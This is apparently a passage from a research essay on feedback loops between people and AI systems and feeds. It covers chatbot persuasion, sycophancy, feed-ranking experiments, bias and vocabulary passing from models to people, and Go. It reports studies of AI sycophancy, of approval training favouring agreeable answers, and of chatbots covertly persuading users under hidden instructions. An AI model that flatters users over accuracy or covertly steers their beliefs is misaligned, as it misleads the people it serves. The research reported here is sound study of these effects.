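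The eight weeks moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the shifts were about 1 and 21 percentage points, and the smaller one could not be distinguished from zero. The larger effect is consistent with *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which found AI more persuasive than professional canvassers and world-championship debaters, mainly because it could supply more information faster.

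The chatbot had few chances to argue covertly. It raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of people in the covert group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and conversation starters to the service. When the subject did come up, the sentences about it typically totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Among people who received the covert argument because they were in the covert group, the estimated effect was still only 0.068. People whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to argue were no more persuaded than the rest.

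The comparison somewhat favors the open conversation, because Velez and colleagues measured its effect immediately afterwards, while many covert remarks were weeks old. For people who had an opening in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099, still less than a third of 0.36, but those people also differed from the others in what they chose to talk about.

The experiment is strong evidence against one form of slow steering, in which a company hides a political message in its assistant's instructions and waits for it to work. It is less directly relevant to steering that an assistant learns from ratings. Velez and colleagues' chatbot had fixed instructions and argued against people's views, whereas approval training would keep whatever kinds of answer people like the runner rated well, and would mostly favour agreeing with him. The assistant also wouldn't have to wait for the subject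 to come up, because the runner mentions his knee himself, every day if it hurts.

Approval training might even remove the kind of steering Velez and colleagues tested. People in the covert group were slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The researchers also reran opening messages from the covert conversations with the instructions for open persuasion. A model that predicts people's preferences scored the openly persuasive replies 0.41 standard deviations lower than the covert ones. Uninvited persuasion, the more effective kind, therefore seems likely to lose approval, although Costello and colleagues' participants, who had been asked to discuss the subject, didn't seem to mind being persuaded.

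Some evidence from politics also counts against slow confirmation. The preprint *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports conversations in which an AI tried either to strengthen or to weaken people's stated views on issues such as housing and immigration. The AI reduced their confidence for up to 21 days, but never increased it. Perhaps people who have just stated a political opinion are already so confident that an AI can add little. It may be easier to increase confidence when people are less sure, like the runner guessing about his shoes or someone with doubts after a quarrel.

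### Do newer models still trade accuracy for approval?

Assistants trained on human approval do learn to steer people. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, for sycophancy over several turns of conversation. With ordinary instructions, the models were often sycophantic. Instructing them to put accuracy first reduced the sycophancy, but they then more often withheld support that users deserved.

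Sycophancy doesn't appear to be growing. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no upward trend. The average model was about as sycophantic as their ordinary chatbot, and much less so than the version they had deliberately made more sycophantic.

Ratings may also be a smaller cause than the GPT-4o episode suggests. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training. Once the models had learned to imitate example answers, but before any preference training, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Three of those four were for the same model, OLMo 3, so the training recipe seems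 to matter. Human approval could also have had an earlier effect through the example answers. Developers often take these from existing chat models, and if ratings made those models agreeable, a new model would learn to be agreeable by imitating them.

Human preferences favor agreeable answers less than many people assume. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three large collections of human choices between answers. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The gap was often largest where the user was right. For mistaken claims about morals or relationships, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the answer they like better. In Community Alignment, which recruited people in five countries to study differences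 in values, people chose the less agreeable answer slightly more often for the same kind of claim. Training on human approval can therefore reward agreement to quite different degrees, depending on whom developers ask and how.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a larger effect after training. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Earlier conversation that revealed someone's personality also raised it, even when that person wasn't the user. Long analytical text on other subjects lowered it slightly. An assistant that remembers its user may therefore become more agreeable without further training or new ratings.

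## Do recommendation feeds change what people want or believe?

To show that a feed changes what people want, an experiment has to find a change that outlasts the feed. Suppose researchers gave half of a group of viewers like Marta a feed full of races for two months, and the other half a feed with none. The first half would click on more races during those months, if only because they were shown more. The researchers would then have to give everyone the same feed, wait a few weeks and check whether the first half still looked for racing more than the second. Even if they did, some of them might only have learned that the sport exists, without any change in what they want.

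The best-known experiments on feeds don't fully answer this question. Several surveyed people while the altered feed was still running, and all of them asked about US politics, not hobbies or tastes. One commonly measured outcome is affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. Researchers often use a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

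### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Around the 2020 presidential election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran experiments with outside academics. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) took a random group of consenting users off the ranked feed for three months and showed them the newest posts first. According to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), a summary by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, participants who kept the ranked feed spent 73% more time on the platform each day than the average monthly user in the US. Those on the chronological feed spent 37% more, so the switch cut their time by about a fifth. On Facebook, the chronological feed showed people 68.8% more content from untrustworthy sources and 43% fewer uncivil posts. But the switch didn't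 significantly change issue polarisation, affective polarisation or political knowledge.

Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that people with the chronological feed spent more time on TikTok and YouTube. They partly swapped one ranked feed for another, so the contrast between the groups was weaker than it looks.

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) left the ranking on but reduced the prominence of everything from friends, pages and groups that shared a user's politics. The experiment had 23,377 participants and ran for three months. Like-minded sources supplied 36.2% of what people saw in the altered feeds, against 53.7% in the ordinary ones. The change had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of attitudes. The experiment was precise enough to rule out effects as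 large as 0.12 standard deviations on each measure, so a moderate effect would have shown up.

People also seem to have kept their preference for agreeable posts. They saw fewer such posts but were more likely to comment on or share the ones they did see. One reason for the lack of change may be that people see little politics on Facebook. For the median user, political posts made up 6.9% of the feed and news 6.7%.

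Another of the experiments removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds, which more than halved the political news in them. Polarisation again didn't change significantly, but participants ended up knowing less about the news. The ordinary feed had therefore affected their beliefs by informing them.

Meta couldn't block any of these results. Michael Wagner, the academic assigned to observe and report on the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but concluded that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

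### Twenty-three minutes of slanted videos

Zeynep Tufekci made a stronger claim about YouTube in the *New York Times* in 2018, writing that its recommendations constantly "up the stakes" and lead viewers from ordinary politics to extremism. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a copy of YouTube's interface to test this and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, participants chose the next one from four recommendations. The balanced version offered two videos on the same side as the one just watched, and the slanted version offered three. A separate experiment instead played a fixed sequence of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more so. The four experiments had 8,883 participants, who watched for 23 minutes on average.

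Slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Conservatives who received them chose liberal videos 12 percentage points less often than conservatives who received balanced recommendations. But choosing at random from the two sets of recommendations would have produced about the same difference, so it could have arisen without any change in taste.

The slanted recommendations hardly changed people's opinions. On a policy scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), they had only two statistically significant effects, of 0.03 and 0.05, both in the same experiment. Sequences that grew more extreme changed opinions no more than sequences that didn't. The real recommendations that Liu and colleagues had collected from YouTube didn't become more extreme. If anything, extreme videos led to slightly more moderate ones.

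Twenty-three minutes of exposure is short compared with years of use but long for a persuasion experiment. Liu and colleagues reviewed a decade of comparable studies in the journal that published theirs and found a median exposure of 101 seconds, which was often enough to shift opinions. A more serious limit is that their recommendations came from a fixed network and didn't draw on anyone's viewing history. The experiment therefore tested how slanted recommendations affect people, but without a system that learned from their responses.

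### Moving hostile posts up or down

Feelings about the other party are easier to change than the Facebook results suggest. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), later published in *Science*, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reordered people's feeds on X, formerly Twitter, without the company's involvement. A browser extension detected posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes and moved them up or down as the page loaded. The experiment had 1,256 participants and lasted ten days, with feeds reranked for about a week.

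People who saw fewer hostile posts became about two points warmer towards the opposing party on the 100-point thermometer, and people who saw more became about two points cooler. The effect was similar for both parties. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern Global News that the extension didn't remove any posts and that participants couldn't tell it had reordered their feeds.

Because the researchers chose which posts to move, they know that the hostile ones caused the change, whereas switching to a chronological feed changes everything at once. The two-point shift is small, and a one-week study can't show that it lasts. It might not, because if people soften within days of seeing fewer hostile posts, some of their hostility probably depended on continuing to see them.

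### Switching X's algorithm on

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for a lasting effect. In the summer of 2023, X let people choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. Independent researchers paid active US users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Since 76% had been using the ranked feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, the study could test both turning the algorithm on for people who hadn't been using it and turning it off for people who had.

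Turning it on moved opinions in a conservative direction. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were:

- 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime
- 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable
- 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively

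On an index of all the questions about policy and current news, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. Of the results in these experiments, the change in priorities comes closest to a change in what people want. Turning the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these views, and turning it on or off did not affect party loyalty or affective polarisation.

Gauthier and colleagues trace the difference to the accounts people follow. The ranked feed contained more posts from conservatives and political activists than the chronological one, and 58% fewer from news organisations. People who switched to the ranked feed were more likely to start following conservative activists, whose posts would still appear if they turned the algorithm off, because the chronological feed also shows posts from followed accounts. The researchers checked what each participant's chronological feed would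 contain and found 60% more posts from conservative accounts for those who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm.

The Facebook results can therefore reveal only those effects of ranking that fade once the ranked feed is removed. If years of ranking had already shaped whom people followed and what they thought, three months without it might show no change, the same result as if ranking had never had any effect. Leaving Facebook also cuts people off from the accounts they follow, so it should have a larger effect, and there is some evidence that it does. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. In another, which Iyer describes, researchers had some of 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users deactivate their accounts for six weeks before the 2020 election. Leaving Facebook lowered self-reported support for Trump,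 though the effect did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

The X study doesn't quite meet the standard of proof either. Gauthier and colleagues surveyed people while they were still on their assigned feeds, and inferred persistence from the group that switched the algorithm off. The lasting change may also be in the accounts people follow rather than in what they believe. Someone who unfollowed the activist accounts might return to her old views within a month.

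The "on" result also rests on only about 1,200 people, who had earlier chosen to turn off X's default feed. They were older and better educated than the other participants and used X more. Adjusting for those differences didn't remove the difference between the "on" and "off" results, but people who reject a default may also differ in ways the surveys didn't record. The effect seems to come mainly from Republicans and Independents, and it was measured during one summer on a single platform under one owner.

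### Where the results agree and where they clash

| Experiment | Length | Affective polarisation | Views on policy and news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues: ranking off | 3 months | No significant change | No significant change |
| Nyhan and colleagues: fewer like-minded posts | 3 months | No measurable change | No measurable change |
| Liu and colleagues: slanted recommendations | 23 minutes | No consistent change | Mostly none, at most 0.05 on a 0–1 scale |
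| Piccardi and colleagues: hostile posts moved up or down | About a week | 2 points out of 100 | Not a main outcome |
| Gauthier and colleagues: ranking off | 7 weeks | No significant change | No significant change |
| Gauthier and colleagues: ranking on | 7 weeks | No significant change | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |

In experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X, turning ranking off did not change people's politics. The result for turning it on doesn't contradict this, because none of the Meta experiments gave a ranked feed to people who had been without one. For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content instead of increasing it, and they warn that the two might not have equal and opposite effects.

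The experiments disagree on affective polarisation, which changed only in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment. Duration can't explain the difference, since a week produced an effect and three months didn't. The amount of hostility each experiment added or removed is a better candidate. Nyhan and colleagues' change reduced uncivil posts only from 3.15% to 2.81% of what people saw. The chronological Facebook feed reduced them much more, but from a similarly low level, and it also showed people more political and untrustworthy content, which may have counteracted the reduction. Piccardi and colleagues targeted little besides hostile political posts, and they did so on X, a far more political platform, where nearly half of the posts in Gauthier and colleagues' data were political.

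The results also depend on which attitudes a study measures. Party loyalty builds up over a lifetime, so a few weeks of posts are unlikely to shift it. Views on a new criminal investigation or a foreign leader are less settled and probably easier to change. Nobody has yet repeated the "on" experiment on another platform, so it isn't clear how much of the result is due to ranking in general and how much is specific to X.

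### What a feed amplifies and what its users say they want

A feed can show people things they would rather not see without changing them. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) collected posts for 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they took the first ten posts that the ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten latest from accounts the user followed. The users read the posts in random order and rated whether they wanted to see more like each one.

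Readers rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall than the posts in the chronological set, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower. Its political posts were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations, and its selection left readers feeling worse about the other political side. These were immediate reactions to single posts, and Milli and colleagues say it is unclear whether they last.

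The researchers also ranked the same posts by what people said they wanted. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it dropped posts from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. The researchers had only about twenty posts to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, so their results can't show what a whole platform ranked this way would look like.

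A newer study suggests how the gap between what people click on and what they want could reinforce itself. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 US users of X about their basic values, such as tradition or caring for others, and compared the answers with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from the accounts people followed tended to match their values (average rank correlation 0.30). But among those posts, the ones the algorithm favoured tended to conflict slightly with their values (correlation −0.15).

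Replies may be the reason. People mostly like and repost things they agree with, but they also reply to things they want to dispute. According to code that the company published in 2023, a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. A woman who cares about animal welfare, for example, might be unable to resist arguing with people who mock it. Each angry reply raises the predicted value of similar posts, so she sees more of them and replies again. Her feed and her behaviour have changed each other, but her values have stayed the same. Someone who saw only her engagement data might conclude that she had come to enjoy the posts she was arguing with.

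Epstein and colleagues call this a "flywheel" and say it still needs a causal test. The evidence on individual engagement is limited because it comes from 149 people, and replies made up only 6.8% of it. The mismatch also depends on politics. In a replication, the algorithm still conflicted with Democrats' values but slightly matched Republicans'.

### What experiments on individuals can miss

Most of these experiments change one person's feed and leave everyone else's alone, so they can miss effects that ranking has on all users. Suppose, as an invented example, that hostility towards the other party would average 40 on a 100-point scale if no platform ranked posts by engagement. Ranking rewards angry posts, so people write more of them, and this raises hostility to 48 for everyone, whichever feed they use. Having a ranked feed of one's own adds another 2. An experiment that moves some users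 to a chronological feed will compare 50 with 48 and find an effect of 2, when the full effect of ranking is 10. The smaller figure is a correct measure of what one person's feed does once ranking has already changed what other people post.

The real experiments fit this picture in several ways. Iyer notes that people on the chronological Facebook feed still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were ranked. The people who write posts also had years to learn what the algorithm rewards, and Milli and colleagues point out that neither their study nor Guess and colleagues' study captures this effect. Liu and colleagues held the supply of videos largely fixed.

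Experiments on individuals also test only half of the feedback loop, the effect of the feed on the person. A chronological feed doesn't adapt to its readers, and neither did the recommendations in Liu and colleagues' study. On a real platform, the ranking model trains on data from so many users that a few thousand volunteers can hardly affect it. In simulations, by contrast, the recommender is retrained on every user's changed behaviour.

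Frances Haugen, the former Facebook product manager who disclosed thousands of the company's internal documents, objected to the timing of the 2020 study. According to Stars and Stripes (2023), she argued that thousands of users had by then joined huge groups that would have flooded any feed, and that Meta already had some of its most aggressive election safeguards in place. Nyhan and colleagues accept that their design can't capture the effects of years of earlier use, but they found no sign that the results differed between long-standing and more recent users. That counts a little against the idea that long exposure had fixed people's views, because newer users' views should then have been easier to change.

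The missing part need not be large or harmful. In the invented example, the extra 8 points could just as easily have been 1 or −3. If a whole platform switched to a chronological feed, accounts that posted constantly would gain the most attention, and people might start writing worse posts than they do now.

A sceptic can go further and argue that if short experiments are too short, long ones are impractical and every null result can be explained away, the theory of large loop effects has little support beyond its plausibility. Liu and colleagues come close to saying this. They had trouble recruiting enough people for such time-consuming studies, and concluded that if the effects are smaller than they could detect, it may be difficult ever to identify them under controlled conditions.

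A short experiment can miss a small effect that would add up over years. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations, a simple experiment needs roughly 16/*d*² people in each group. That is about 1,100 for an effect of 0.12, 18,000 for 0.03 and 160,000 for 0.01, although good data on people's earlier attitudes can reduce these numbers a lot. A feed that moved opinion by 0.01 a month would shift it by 0.6 over five years, far more than any of these experiments found, but a three-month study would have to be large enough to detect a shift of only 0.03. Such small effects may not accumulate, however. Nyhan and colleagues note that the effects of information on opinions are often temporary, and an effect that fades each month would never get near 0.6.

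The sceptic is right that those who claim large effects bear the burden of proof. The null results also count heavily against the popular version of the theory, in which feeds radicalise ordinary users within weeks or in a single sitting. But the rest of the theory can be tested. If early exposure leaves lasting traces, turning an algorithm on should have a larger effect than turning it off. Gauthier and colleagues' results fit that prediction, and could easily have contradicted it. Effects on what people write are harder to test, because an experiment would have to change the feeds of whole communities at once, and only the platforms can readily do that.

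## Do people take on the biases, habits and words of the machines they use?

Glickman and Sharot's *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024) reports a series of laboratory experiments, with 1,401 participants, that followed a single error from people into a model and then into other people, which the feed experiments could not do. The person's judgement moves towards the machine's, the reverse of sycophancy.

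### A bias passes through a model and back

In the main experiment, 50 people each saw 100 arrays of 12 faces, for half a second at a time, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers. The network classified 65% of new arrays as more sad.

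The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were noisy. If a coin lands heads 53% of the time, betting on heads every time wins more often than betting on heads 53% of the time. Similarly, when the faces provide little information, a network trained to match people's answers will match more of them by always giving the more common answer. Glickman and Sharot checked this by training the network on random labels, 53% of them "more sad", and it then answered "more sad" every time. When the labels were accurate and 53% were still "more sad", its bias stayed at 3 points. People's real answers, which were right 63% of the time, produced a bias between the two.

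Next, 50 new people did the task alongside the network. On each of 300 trials they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own. They switched in about a third of disagreements, but their first answers, given before they saw the network's, also moved towards "more sad". Before working with the network, they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. The share of "more sad" first answers rose from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last. It averaged 56.3% across the blocks, 0.84 standard deviations above the baseline.

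Other groups of 50 tested whether a human partner would have the same effect, and whether people's beliefs about their partner mattered.

| Whose answers people saw | What they were told | Rise in "more sad" answers over baseline |
|---|---|---|
| The network's | A network's | 6.4 points |
| The network's | A person's | 3.9 points |
| Other people's | A network's | 2.5 points |
| Other people's | Other people's | 0.9 points, not significant |

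The network had more influence partly because its answers were more biased and partly because people gave more weight to answers they believed came from AI. Participants switched their answers in 32% of disagreements when human answers were labelled as coming from AI, compared with 11% when they knew the answers were human.

Glickman and Sharot didn't train another network on the new participants' answers, so they tested only one pass of the bias from people to a network and back to people. Further passes wouldn't necessarily increase the bias, since people working alone tended to correct themselves. The original 50 participants answered "more sad" 57% of the time in their first block but only 52% afterwards.

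Accurate machines improved people's judgement in much the same way. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of a set of dots was moving right. An algorithm that overstated the figure by 25 percentage points raised people's estimates by about 2 points. One that was always correct reduced their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. Glickman and Sharot compared the two effects on a common scale and found them equally strong, but participants thought the biased algorithm had influenced them less.

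The effect also appeared with Stable Diffusion, a commercial image generator that showed White men in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. When asked which of six faces most likely belonged to a financial manager, people picked the White man 32% of the time before briefly viewing those pictures and 38% afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such rise.

All of these measurements came within a single study session, and Glickman and Sharot leave open how long the changes last. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), Vicente and Matute had already tested whether an AI's influence continues after its help ends. Their experiment, with 199 people, compared those who had help from a biased AI with those who had none. The task simulated a medical diagnosis that people could do well unaided, and the AI's errors were easy to see. Even so, people who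 had worked with the AI kept making its mistakes when they decided alone. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (2026) reports that a warning reduces this carry-over. Warnings are easy to give, but they depend on someone knowing that the system makes errors.

### Playing differently for the machine

People may also change their behaviour because they know that a machine is learning from it. The ultimatum game is a simple way to test this. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers they consider unfair.

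Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, told some people deciding whether to accept proposed splits of money that their choices would train an AI to make proposals. Across five experiments, these people were more likely to reject unfair splits than people who hadn't been told this. Each experiment had roughly 200–300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024).

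In an earlier paper, *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), 213 people responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10. People who thought they were training an AI rejected offers of $3 or less more often than the others did, a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations, but treated larger offers the same. Turning down $3 cost them at most 15 cents, because people received only 5% of the amount from one randomly chosen round. Those training the AI expected to meet it later, so they might have rejected low offers to get better ones for themselves, but a further experiment found the same behaviour in people whose AI would deal only with others.

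In the 2024 study, Treiman and colleagues invited people to play again and told them that their choices would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one in the first session kept playing as they had before. The researchers conclude that the behaviour had become a habit. Another possibility is that the first session led people to think about fairness and raised their standards, which would be a preference change. Rejections alone don't show which explanation is right.

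People's motives are also uncertain. Kool told WashU that participants might have been following an urge to reject unfair offers, with little thought for the future. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) tested this by having people train an AI that would respond to proposals instead of making them. Accepting low offers would earn them money immediately and teach the AI to accept low offers from them later. They still rejected unfair offers, which suggests they acted more on intuition than calculation.

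Either way, developers can't safely treat training data as a neutral record of what people prefer. Marta might scroll past a race she would have enjoyed because she wants her feed to go back to bicycle repair, and the log would record a dislike she doesn't have. People can also train a system with hostile aims, as Twitter users did in 2016 when they deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist and sexist messages. Microsoft took it offline within 16 hours. If people keep acting differently after the training ends, as they did in the bargaining game, this will affect even data that developers collect later for another purpose.

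A developer who uses people's choices during training to predict what they will accept when no machine is learning would get the wrong answer. For offers in a bargaining game, those choices may still be the better record, because they could show what people think a machine ought to learn.

### From chatbots into speech

Words that ChatGPT uses unusually often became more common in writing soon after its release, but this is weak evidence that people adopted them, because people can paste in a word without adopting it. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) therefore studied speech in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 737,083 hours of conversation from 824,634 podcast episodes, which they selected with software that separates spontaneous from scripted talk.

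To find the words that ChatGPT uses more often than people do, the researchers had models edit texts that people had written and counted which words became more common. "Delve" ranked at or near the top. They then estimated how often podcasters would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never existed, using a synthetic control, which is a weighted mix of words that ChatGPT uses about as often as people do. They chose the weights so that the mix rose and fell in frequency as "delve" did before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Any gap between "delve" and the mix after that date is the estimated effect of ChatGPT.

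In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" was 44% above its synthetic control 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release, with a 95% confidence interval of 22% to 63%. The estimates were 32% for education and 31% for business, though the education result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. In sports podcasts, its use fell slightly. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them by a margin that chance is unlikely to explain.

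Use of "delve" then declined, and in the last six months of data (to April 2026) it was 15% below its synthetic control in science and technology podcasts and 35% below in a sample covering all subjects. By then the word was well known as a sign of AI writing, and newer OpenAI models used it much less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" attracted less attention and remained more common.

The podcast data are good evidence that ChatGPT's release caused the rise. The effect disappeared when Yakura and colleagues repeated the analysis with each of 28 earlier months as the release date. But the data can't show how a word reached a particular speaker, who might have picked it up from a chatbot, an AI-edited article or another podcaster. The software that screens out scripted talk is also only about 90% accurate, so the data may include hosts using notes that a chatbot wrote.

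People may pick up a chatbot's words by talking with it. In one experiment, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that had secret instructions to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

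Because the synonym each person saw was random, the experiment shows that the chatbot caused the difference. It doesn't show that the difference lasts beyond a few minutes, or that chatbots influence word choice more than people do, since people copy the words of human partners to a similar degree. But one model talks to millions of people, far more than a friend who says "delve" can influence.

### Two weeks without an assistant

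A person's habits may change more than their vocabulary when an assistant takes over small tasks that used to involve other people. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this by randomly assigning 625 US adults to go without AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. The participants used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical purposes, and had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services.

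Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group (p = 0.03). The fourteen-day group also reported more frequent in-person contact, by 0.18 standard deviations, and slightly more social support. The gap in time spent socialising widened as the days passed. Some people described asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of ChatGPT, though only 7.7% of the written answers included such remarks. The study found no significant effect on mood, broader well-being or hours worked.

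Two weeks after the break ended, the fourteen-day group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. They also said they were using AI less than the one-day group, but the usage records some of them shared showed no significant difference. The lower loneliness may therefore come from contacts they had renewed during the break or a change in how they saw themselves.

There are several reasons to be cautious about these results. The loneliness effect is small, and everyone knew which group they were in. In the one-day group, who stood to earn much less, 74% completed the survey at the end of the two weeks, compared with 86% of the fourteen-day group. Zhao and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for the difference in dropout, but they could only adjust using differences they had recorded.

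The experiment also partly shows how much people lose by leaving a system they have adapted to. These users spent no less time with other people and, as far as Zhao and colleagues could detect, no more time at work. How much work they got done is unknown. The effect on loneliness was larger for people with older accounts, but it didn't depend on how many minutes a day they used ChatGPT. Perhaps assistants replace other people gradually, as users settle into routines.

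### What Go players learned

Professional play of the board game Go is the best-documented case of people improving under a machine's influence. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol, and over the next year or so superhuman programs became available to players. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used one such program, KataGo, to grade 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play hardly changed from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply.

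Players also began to leave known sequences earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues looked at the first move in each game that created a sequence not found in earlier records. Before the programs arrived, these novel moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves on the researchers' quality index. Afterwards, novel moves improved by about 1.11 points and other moves by about 0.60, which narrowed the gap to roughly 0.09.

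Memorising the program's moves can't explain all of the improvement. Quality also rose among the 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and it rose after the twentieth move, by which point 99% of games had reached a sequence nobody had played before.

Comparing the years before and after 2016 can't rule out other causes, but a natural experiment helps to do so. *Computers and chess masters* describes a study of Korean players who had no access to the new programs during their army service. These players didn't improve significantly, while players with access did.

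*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) analysed the opening moves of 118,348 games of go played since 1600 and found that AI had caused only a modest, short-lived disruption. The variety of openings has recently declined, as many small groups of players have merged into a few large ones. This is compatible with the findings of Shin and colleagues, because players can choose from fewer openings and still reach unfamiliar positions sooner.

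Go differs from the face task in two ways that probably matter. Bad moves tend to lose games, so players can test the machine's advice without relying on the machine. The later programs also learned only from their own games, so although players adapted to the programs, players' mistakes couldn't enter the training data and come back amplified.

### Is there still an untouched baseline?

If chatbots influence what people say even when no chatbot is present, the new data people produce are no longer independent of the models that will be trained on those data. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, distinguish this problem from model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output gradually lose information about the real world. Developers can resist model collapse by keeping old data, filtering out machine-written text or paying people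 for fresh material. But these measures can't remove AI's influence on the people who produce new data. A podcaster speaking without notes would pass any filter for machine-written text and might still say "meticulous" because of ChatGPT. Yakura and colleagues draw the same conclusion about human language in general.

The argument is sound but limited, because losing a perfectly untouched population is less serious than losing all useful information about people. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that print and search engines had already changed how people think. The important questions are how large AI's influence is and whether it pushes everyone in the same direction. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno acknowledge that most studies measure people's intentions or reported use of AI, and few observe whether people rely on it for important decisions. Nobody has yet studied the full loop, in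 which what people produce becomes more alike and is then used to train the next generation of models.

They also name forces that could keep people's decisions from becoming alike:

- People ask for different things in different ways.
- Developers in different cultures may build different models.
- Personalised systems give different people different answers.
- Users can check advice against opposing arguments or sources.
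- Some people avoid algorithms, especially after seeing them make mistakes.

These forces reduce sameness more than they reduce dependence. A podcaster who avoids "delve" because it sounds like ChatGPT is still choosing words in response to ChatGPT. Personalisation can keep people different from one another while tying each of them more closely to a system that adapts to them. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues expect drift where people and systems are tied together in this way.

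Using a variety of models looks more promising, provided that their errors differ. The dots experiment included a third algorithm whose errors were as large on average as the biased algorithm's but fell randomly on either side of the truth, and it produced no detectable bias in people. The biases of models that lean in different directions might similarly cancel out, but models that share a bias would have the same effect as the single biased algorithm.

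Researchers can measure AI's influence without a population unexposed to it, by randomly varying what people encounter, as in the synonym game. Zhao and colleagues expect experiments that take AI away from users to become more necessary as non-users become scarce. But these experiments, like those that turn off a feed's ranking, can't detect changes that outlast the break.

Old records can fill some of that gap. KataGo could grade a move from 1950 as easily as one from 2021, because the players had written down every move and good play means the same thing in both years. Few other activities have such complete records from before AI.

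## When does being shaped by a machine undermine a person's agency?

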